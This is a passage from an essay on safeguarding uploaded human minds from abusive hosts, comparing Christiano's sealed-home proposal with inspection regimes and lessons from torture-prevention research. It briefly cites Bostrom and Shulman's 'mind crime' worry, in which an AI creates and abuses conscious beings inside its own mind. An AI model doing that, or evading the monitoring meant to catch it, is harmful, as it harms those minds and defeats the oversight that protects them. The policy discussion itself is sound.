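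Access to a lawyer would be harder to provide. Petersen reports that terrorist suspects in Spain could not speak to their appointed lawyer, who only witnessed their statement to the police. An uploaded person might be able to speak freely to a lawyer, but the host could read the conversation from the person's brain state afterwards. Without a sealed home, the rule would have to forbid the host from doing this and punish the host if anyone found out that it had.

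Carver and Handley also found less torture where courts relied less on confessions. A signed agreement between a host and an uploaded person deserves similar caution. If courts required other evidence that the terms were fair, the host would gain less from getting the signature by force or repeated attempts.

Medical examinations and interviews help only if the examiner is independent and the victim can speak without fear. Petersen notes that guards sometimes listen in, and that monitors may end up talking to powerful prisoners who share bribes with the staff. In Hungary, people who accused officers of abuse could be charged with slander. A host could retaliate more quietly, by running a complainant more slowly or mistreating a copy the inspectors don't know about. An inspector would therefore need to choose whom to interview from an independent register, and return often enough to notice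 reprisals.

### Sealing and inspection

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to inspect any hardware that could house digital minds, but acknowledge that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Christiano's sealed home would keep out both the host and inspectors unless the person let them in.

The case for sealing is that someone who bribes, deceives or impersonates inspectors could use their access to get in. An intruder could copy an uploaded person's whole mind in one visit, so the person has more to lose than a householder whose home the police search. Sealing also makes the person's testimony about how the host treats them more reliable, especially if the single-timeline protection works too, and this reduces their need for an inspector.

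The main argument for inspection is that someone other than the resident could be harmed. Bostrom and Shulman warn of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them, and say that regulators may need to monitor even private thought. A human emulation probably could not do this by thinking, but the owner of a sealed home could use its computers to run a stolen copy of somebody else, or to plan a crime with other people. An abuser could also build a sealed home around a victim and keep control of its keys, and outsiders would see a private home whose resident never asked for help.

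Limiting a home's computing would reduce the danger without anyone having to look inside. Emulating a human brain on 20,000 GPUs would take about a million times as much computing as Christiano allows for a home. A home with only enough computing for its own needs could not run a second human mind at a useful speed, though it might still run much simpler minds, such as an emulated insect. And if the encryption hid how a resident divided the total computing, they could live at half speed and use the remaining computing to run a prisoner.

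Another compromise is to put the inspector inside the home before sealing it. The inspector would answer only a few fixed questions, such as how many people were running there and whether each had their own keys, and the host would learn nothing else. But a mistake in the inspector would be hard to correct later, and a resident who found a way to deceive it could keep doing so.

A home could also require authorisation from both the resident and a court before admitting an inspector. Requiring the court's approval would protect a resident whom the host had pressured into agreeing, and requiring the resident's approval would protect them from a corrupt or hostile court. This would suit Ruth if she suspected that someone had tampered with her home and wanted proof. It would not help a victim trapped in somebody else's home, because the abuser would refuse. The home could let a court overrule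 the resident, perhaps with the agreement of independent key holders, but Ruth's privacy would then depend on those key holders refusing improper requests.
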